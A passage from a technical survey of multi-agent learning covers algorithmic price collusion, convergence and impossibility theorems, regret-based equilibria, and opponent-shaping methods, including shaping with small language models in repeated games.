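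| Calvano and colleagues | Pricing | One period | ε-greedy, fading to zero | High prices when learning ends |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* | Prisoner's Dilemma | None | ε-greedy, constant | Lasting cycles if ε is below a threshold |
| Xu and Zhao | Simple price competition | None | ε-greedy, constant and close to zero | Competitive prices, often after a very long wait |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Prisoner's Dilemma | One period | ε-greedy, constant at 0.1 to 0.2 | Mostly cooperation or mostly defection, depending on payoffs, γ and ε |

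Too little exploration is therefore a good explanation for high prices among sellers that have no memory and explore very rarely, but it cannot explain all cooperation between learners that remember the past. It is still unclear whether it explains Calvano and colleagues' result, because their learners chose among 15 prices and Meylahn and Schäfer's had only two actions.

Firms might not choose to explore so little, either. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023, revised August 2026), two players each choose how much their Q-learning algorithm explores. In every equilibrium, both earn more than in the competitive outcome. In the simulations, they tended to explore too much, which lowered their joint profit.

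The practical danger is also uncertain. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude when ε was large enough.

### Telling a temporary phase from an equilibrium

Goll and colleagues recommend tracking every Q-value as well as the policy, because a Q-value may drift while the policy looks constant. But in their cooperative run, the Q-value for defection would also have looked flat for long stretches, since an agent might defect only once in 270,000 steps. Researchers should therefore also count the updates to each Q-value. At α = 0.01, it takes about 460 updates for the starting value's weight to fall to 1%.

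In a similar check, Calvano and colleagues found that at α = 0.15, exploration alone updated each Q-value about 20 times on average. That many updates reduce the starting value's weight to about 4%. But this count doesn't show whether the updates reflect the rival's current behavior, and many of them came from periods when the rival was also exploring heavily.

A more direct check is to freeze one agent's policy and calculate what the other could earn against it. In Goll and colleagues' cooperative phase, each agent earned 3 per step when it could have earned 5, a loss of 40%. Calvano and colleagues' sellers lost 0.2% on average in the same kind of test. This is good evidence that the sellers were not making as large a mistake as Goll and colleagues' agents, but it doesn't show that the high prices would survive if both sellers resumed exploring.

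Running the learning process from different initial Q-values shows whether the result depends on them. Meylahn and Schäfer used ten starting points for each setting: all Q-values at the maximum, all at the minimum, the correct values for each of three equilibria, and five random sets. They treated the process as settled if the share of time spent on each of the main strategies differed by less than five percentage points between runs. When α and ε were both low, runs could still give different results after 200 million periods, so the main study used only values of 0.1 or more.

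Running much longer helps only if the agents keep exploring. If ε has almost reached zero, another million periods will add hardly any evidence about neglected actions. Even with constant exploration, some phases outlast any feasible simulation, as the wait of 10 trillion steps at γ = 0.9 illustrates. A stability calculation is then more useful than a longer run. (A Lyapunov exponent measured during the phase is no substitute, because it describes only the behaviour seen so far.)

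Researchers can also pair a learner with a fixed opponent that tries to exploit it. Suppose an agent from Goll and colleagues' cooperative phase meets an opponent that always defects. The agent earns 0 from cooperating, but its Q-value for cooperation falls by only 0.2% per step. The Q-value takes about 900 steps to fall from 15 to 2.5, and the opponent earns 5 in almost all of them. A seller that had learned to punish price cuts would respond within a few periods.

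The opponent in this test should exploit the learner, not just be unfamiliar to it. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* cites a 2021 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which high prices fell to competitive levels when trained algorithms were paired with new opponents. This shows that the strategies depended on their training partners, but two strategies can be best responses to each other and still fail against unfamiliar opponents.

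## Whether any choice of parameters can remove the problem

A programmer who knows the game in advance can often choose parameters that make independent learners settle. Small learning rates work in Matching Pennies, unequal ones stabilise the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a high enough temperature works in the networks that Leonte and colleagues studied. Goll and colleagues still regard batch updates and frequency adjustment as treatments for a symptom. One way to test that view is to ask whether any learning rule, with any settings, could work in every game.

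### Learners that ignore each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a very large class can remove the problem. They call a rule *uncoupled* if the way an agent changes its policy does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. The change may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, so an uncoupled agent can know far more than an independent learner does. Even so, no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one equilibrium.

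The theorem assumes that policies change smoothly in continuous time and without randomness, and that the direction of change depends only on the current policies. The equilibrium must also be stable in the strict sense that small deviations die out exponentially. Earlier results of this kind had assumed that agents move towards higher payoffs, but Hart and Mas-Colell did not need this assumption.

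One of their proofs uses a three-player game with two actions that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each earns 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time.

Suppose player 3 now earns 1.1 instead of 1 when it plays the first action and player 1 plays the second. Player 3 is then indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays the first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. That becomes player 1's equilibrium probability, while the other two stay at 0.5. The argument then runs as follows:

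1. If the rule works in the altered game, player 1 must stop moving when it plays 0.524 and the others play 0.5.
2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule ignores player 3's. So player 1 must also stop moving at 0.524 in the original game, where the correct probability is 0.5.
3. The same holds for every probability near 0.5. In the original game, therefore, nothing pulls player 1 back if it alone drifts away from equilibrium, and the same is true of the other two players.
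4. The numbers that describe each player's pull on itself are the diagonal entries of the system's Jacobian matrix, and all three are 0. Their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which would have to be negative if the equilibrium were stable.

Boltzmann learners do have a pull of this kind, because forgetting old rewards draws them back towards random choice. In an original calculation for Jordan's game, with γ = 0 and all Q-values updated from average rewards, small deviations die out above T = 0.25 if α is small enough, but grow below 0.25 for every α. In the altered game, player 1's probability settles at about 0.520 when T = 0.3 and at 0.503 when T = 1, while the Nash probability is 0.524. A high enough temperature therefore makes the agents stable, but slightly away from the Nash equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents reach a quantal response equilibrium,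 which is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not strictly cover ordinary Q-learning, because Q-learning is random and its state includes Q-values as well as policies. But it covers models that describe learning by policies alone, and it partly supports Goll and colleagues. Tuning can fix the problem in a particular game, sometimes with only a small error, but there is no reason to expect one setting to work in every game.

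### What escapes the theorem

Uncoupled rules can converge in special classes of game, such as two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions. In a zero-sum game, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, so it loses no information by ignoring the opponent's payoffs.

Randomness helps too, provided the agents have some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied agents that see everyone's actions and know their own payoffs. If the agents recall only the last round, no uncoupled rule finds a non-random equilibrium in every game that has one, but recalling two rounds is enough. Under the two-round rule, an agent repeats its action if no one changed actions between the two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action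 at random. Once the agents happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there.

This is exhaustive search, and it is extremely slow. With ten players, three actions each and a single equilibrium, there are 59,049 combinations of actions. The agents have to hit the right one twice in a row, which takes roughly 3.5 billion rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell also found that even a mild restriction on the search can make it fail. If agents in Jordan's game never play their currently worst action, they don't reach the equilibrium.

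In games whose equilibria are all random, agents with a long enough finite memory can reach an approximate equilibrium, but they still need to see each other's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that agents that see only their own rewards, as independent learners do, would have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, so at best they would be near one with high probability.

The games that cause trouble may also be uncommon. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that agents playing best replies with inertia reach a non-random equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − e^(−cn) of the n-player games that have one, where c is a positive constant. The exceptions become rare as players are added. Sanders and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they studied a different learning rule and included games without a non-random equilibrium.

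### Sharing payoffs does not always help

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) showed in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that there are games in which the problem remains even if agents use each other's payoffs. Their theorem covers every deterministic rule that moves policies continuously, whatever the agents know about each other.

The proof uses a two-player game with three actions each, in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. It assumes a learning rule that keeps agents at an equilibrium once they are there, and under which some measure of distance from equilibrium always falls elsewhere and is constant along the loop. Such a rule would continuously shrink the whole space of policies into a thin ring around the loop. The ring has a hole that the original space lacks, and continuous motion of this kind cannot create one, so no such rule exists for this game.

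The game is *degenerate*, meaning that its equilibria form a continuum only because of exact coincidences in the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by extending the theorem, in a range of similar games, to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1 by changing only its own strategy. That version requires agents to stop at every approximate equilibrium. Neither version applies to random rules.

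*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) emphasises how narrow the 2023 theorem is. In every non-degenerate game, a rule that moves all agents straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges. But the rule requires computing that equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no fast general method for this exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has the same flaw: even a single step is too hard to compute. They prove this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, and explain why a general proof may be hard to find.

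### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

These theorems matter less if agents can do well without converging. *Regret*, a common measure of performance, is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing the best single action against the others' actual play. An agent has no regret in the long run if its average regret per round falls to 0 or below.

The matching concept for a group is the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no agent could earn more on average by committing to one fixed action in advance. If all agents have no regret in the long run, the distribution of the action combinations they have played approaches the set of these equilibria.

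Matching Pennies gives a simple example. Suppose the players repeat this cycle, in which each change is a best reply to the round before:

| Round | First player | Second player | First player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

Both players earn 0 on average. Always showing heads or always showing tails would also have earned each of them 0, so neither has any regret, and the distribution that gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4 is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet the players keep cycling through the combinations, and either could win every round by predicting the other's next move. The equilibrium condition constrains only averages over the whole record, so gains at some points in the cycle can cancel losses at others.

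In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an earlier version of their paper, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out that strong guarantees about averages can hold even when play is periodic or chaotic.

The condition does rule out some bad behaviour. In the earlier example of fictitious play, two agents wanted to choose different actions but kept choosing the same one, alternating between A and B. If each earns 1 when their actions differ and 0 otherwise, both earn nothing, although either could have averaged 0.5 per round by always playing A while the other alternated. Regret captures this failure because it depends on which actions the agents played together, not just on how often each agent played A or B.

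Settling does not guarantee low regret either. At the quantal response equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma for T = 1, each agent loses about 0.28 per step by cooperating 22.7% of the time.

Regret also ignores how the other players would react, because it holds their actions fixed. Two Tit-for-Tat players who always cooperate earn 3 per round, and each has a regret of 2 because defecting would have earned 5 against the same moves. But the partner would have retaliated against a defection. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues likewise note that the standard definition is no longer adequate against an opponent that adapts.

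### A guarantee for games with several states

In a game with several states, an agent's action can change the states that follow and therefore what every agent learns. The record of play does not show what would have happened under a different policy. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, August 2026, revised November) uses a more modest comparison that avoids this problem. For each visit to a state, it calculates what an agent would have gained by playing some fixed action at that step if everyone had followed their current policies from the next step on. If the agents treat the previous round as the state, this comparison includes a Tit-for-Tat partner's retaliation.

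The corresponding equilibrium is the *Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium*. It is defined by a distribution over sets of policies, with one policy for each agent. A set is drawn from this distribution, and then a state is drawn according to how often those policies visit it. The agents see the state but not which policies were drawn. The distribution is an equilibrium if, in every state that occurs, no agent would gain on average by replacing its current action with a fixed one. With only one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium.

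In one of D'Andrea and Light's examples, two agents decide whether to invest in a shared resource. When the resource is in poor condition, each wants to invest only if the other probably won't. D'Andrea and Light's definition allows an even mixture of two pairs of policies. In each pair, one agent invests with probability 2/3 and the other never invests, and the agents swap roles between the pairs. On average, each agent invests a third of the time, although neither ever has a policy of investing with probability 1/3.

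D'Andrea and Light show that agents approach this kind of equilibrium if they succeed at two standard tasks:

- In each state, the agent must have no regret in the long run about its choice among actions, using its own estimates of their values.
- Those estimates must be accurate for the policies that all agents are following at the time.

With N agents, the average gain still available differs from the average regret by at most 2N times the average error in the estimates. A moving target is therefore acceptable as long as the estimates stay accurate while it moves.

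An actor-critic algorithm can provably drive its critic's error to 0, even if the agents' policies never settle. At the nth visit to a state, the actor updates its policy with a step proportional to n^(−c), and the critic updates its value estimates with a step proportional to n^(−b), where 0.5 < b < c < 1. With b = 0.55 and c = 0.9, the critic's step is about 11 times the actor's after a thousand updates of each and about 126 times after a million. Because every agent has both a fast critic and a slow actor, the agents do not have to agree on which of them learns slowly. Exploration fades slowly enough to keep every estimate up to date. The proof divides time into blocks in which the critic makes real progress while the policies hardly change.

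The guaranteed speed is very low. After T steps, the expected gain still available is at most a constant times T^(−r), where r can be any number below

1/(2N(d + 1) + 4)

Here d is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. With two agents and d = 1, r is below 1/12, so learning must run more than 4,096 times as long to halve the bound. With ten agents, it must run about 18 trillion times as long. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so actual learning may be much faster.

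D'Andrea and Light also analyse a policy-gradient method in which agents keep their policies fixed during each episode and all update them between episodes. Its bound falls with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes, regardless of the number of agents. This method needs only an agent's own rewards, whereas the actor-critic also needs the other agents' actions.

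The guarantee concerns averages, so it is of little use for predicting behaviour at any particular moment. A traffic authority could learn that no driver would have gained much on average from a fixed change, but not which road will be jammed at eight o'clock tomorrow. Large mistakes can remain in states that the agents rarely visit, because those states barely affect the average. The equilibrium can also be poor for everyone, since D'Andrea and Light bound total rewards only in games that meet an extra condition. They also prove that suitable algorithms can produce every equilibrium of this kind, so the two tasks alone cannot narrow down which one the agents will reach.

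### Changing what agents know

Another response is to drop the assumption that makes a learner independent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five categories by how they deal with other agents that change:

| Category | Assumption about the others | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | They never change | Ordinary Q-learning | Estimates go out of date |
| Forget | They change, so recent evidence matters most | "Win or learn fast" | Guarantees may fail against other algorithms |
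| Respond to target opponents | They belong to a known type | Minimax Q-learning, which expects the opponent to minimise the agent's reward | Poor play if the assumption is wrong |
| Learn opponent models | They follow a fixed strategy and rarely switch | Learning a model of the current strategy | New data needed after each switch |
| Theory of mind | They reason about the agent | Best replies to predicted best replies | Heavy computation and assumed starting strategies |

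Adjusting the learning rate, the temperature or the replay buffer size changes how an agent ignores or forgets, but doesn't move it into any of the other three categories.

A simple opponent model can remove one cause of oscillation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that sees the other's moves and knows the reward table needs to estimate only one number, the other's probability of cooperating. Every round provides evidence about that number, whichever action the agent takes, so its estimate of the value of cooperating no longer lags behind its estimate for defecting. But the estimated probability still lags when the opponent's behavior changes. In Matching Pennies, two agents that always play the best response to the other's latest move would repeat the four-round cycle above.

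Training with shared information, as multi-agent PPO does for its value estimates, removes more of the problem. In a one-state game with γ = 0, a central critic that sees both actions has to learn only the fixed reward table. The policy still has a moving target, because the best action depends on what the other agent does. With several states, the critic's target moves too, because future values change when the policies do.

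If one central learner chooses all the actions, there are no other learners to move its target. But the number of joint actions grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the central learner requires data from every agent, which rival firms are unlikely to share.

### Shaping how others learn

An agent can also try to influence how the others learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces this approach to LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and others introduced in 2018. An ordinary policy-gradient learner works out how changing its policy would affect its reward against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent adds a second term for how the change would alter the opponent's next update and how that update would affect the LOLA agent's reward. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls these the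 direct term and the shaping term.

Matching Pennies shows what the extra term does. Let u and v be the amounts by which the first and second players' probabilities of heads exceed 0.5. The first player earns 4uv on average and the second earns −4uv. Without shaping, the first player's gradient is 4v and the second's is −4u, so with very small steps they circle the equilibrium forever. If the second player's step size is β, its next update changes v by −4βu. That gives the first player a shaping term of −16βu, and its full gradient becomes

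4v − 16βu

The shaping term always pulls the first player back towards showing heads 50% of the time. With small steps, both players spiral into the equilibrium, even if only the first player uses shaping. For example, if the first player shows heads 60% of the time against an opponent at exactly 50%, the direct term is 0, but the shaping term moves the first player back before the opponent can exploit the imbalance.

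The first player needs the second player's payoffs and learning rule to calculate that term, so LOLA is not uncoupled. Garcia Segura and colleagues also list as drawbacks that estimates of the derivatives are noisy and that LOLA looks only one update ahead. Its best-known success is in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where pairs of LOLA agents learned Tit-for-Tat.

Later methods reduce these drawbacks. M-FOS, from 2022, learns by trial and error how its behaviour affects an opponent over many of the opponent's updates. It needs no model of the opponent, but its two-level design is hard to scale up. Differentiable belief-based shaping simplifies the calculation by predicting changes in the opponent's beliefs instead of changes in all its parameters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and others published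 in 2025. It favours actions that benefit the other agents when recent play has gone well for the learning agent, and actions that harm them when it has gone badly. It can be built into PPO and works with more than two agents, but it requires estimates of how good each action is for the others.

Garcia Segura and colleagues extended shaping to language models, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that each treated the other as part of the environment learned to defect and earned 1 per round. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper, which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated once for every five updates by its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, shapers steered their opponents into outcomes the shapers could exploit. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping improved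 the results for both players. Because the shaper also learned more slowly than its opponent, part of its advantage may have come from the difference in speed.

### When every agent models the others

LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false for both agents if both use LOLA. In Matching Pennies the mistake is harmless, because each player's shaping term still pulls its probability of playing heads towards 0.5. In general, though, an agent would have to model its opponent as a LOLA learner to be correct. The opponent would then have to model an agent that models LOLA learners, and so on.

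Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the same regress in theory-of-mind methods. The lowest level is an assumed strategy, each higher level is a best reply to those below, and nothing in the method determines where to stop. Suppose the second player in Matching Pennies expects the first to show heads. The second player's best reply is tails. The first player's best reply to that is tails, the second's is then heads, and the first's is heads again. Players who think further ahead go through the same four combinations as before, but in their reasoning instead of in their play.

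The regress ends only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are each a best reply to the others. To find one by reasoning alone, the agents would need to know everyone's payoffs and solve the computational problem that Biggar and colleagues describe. If there were several equilibria, the agents would also have to pick the same one.
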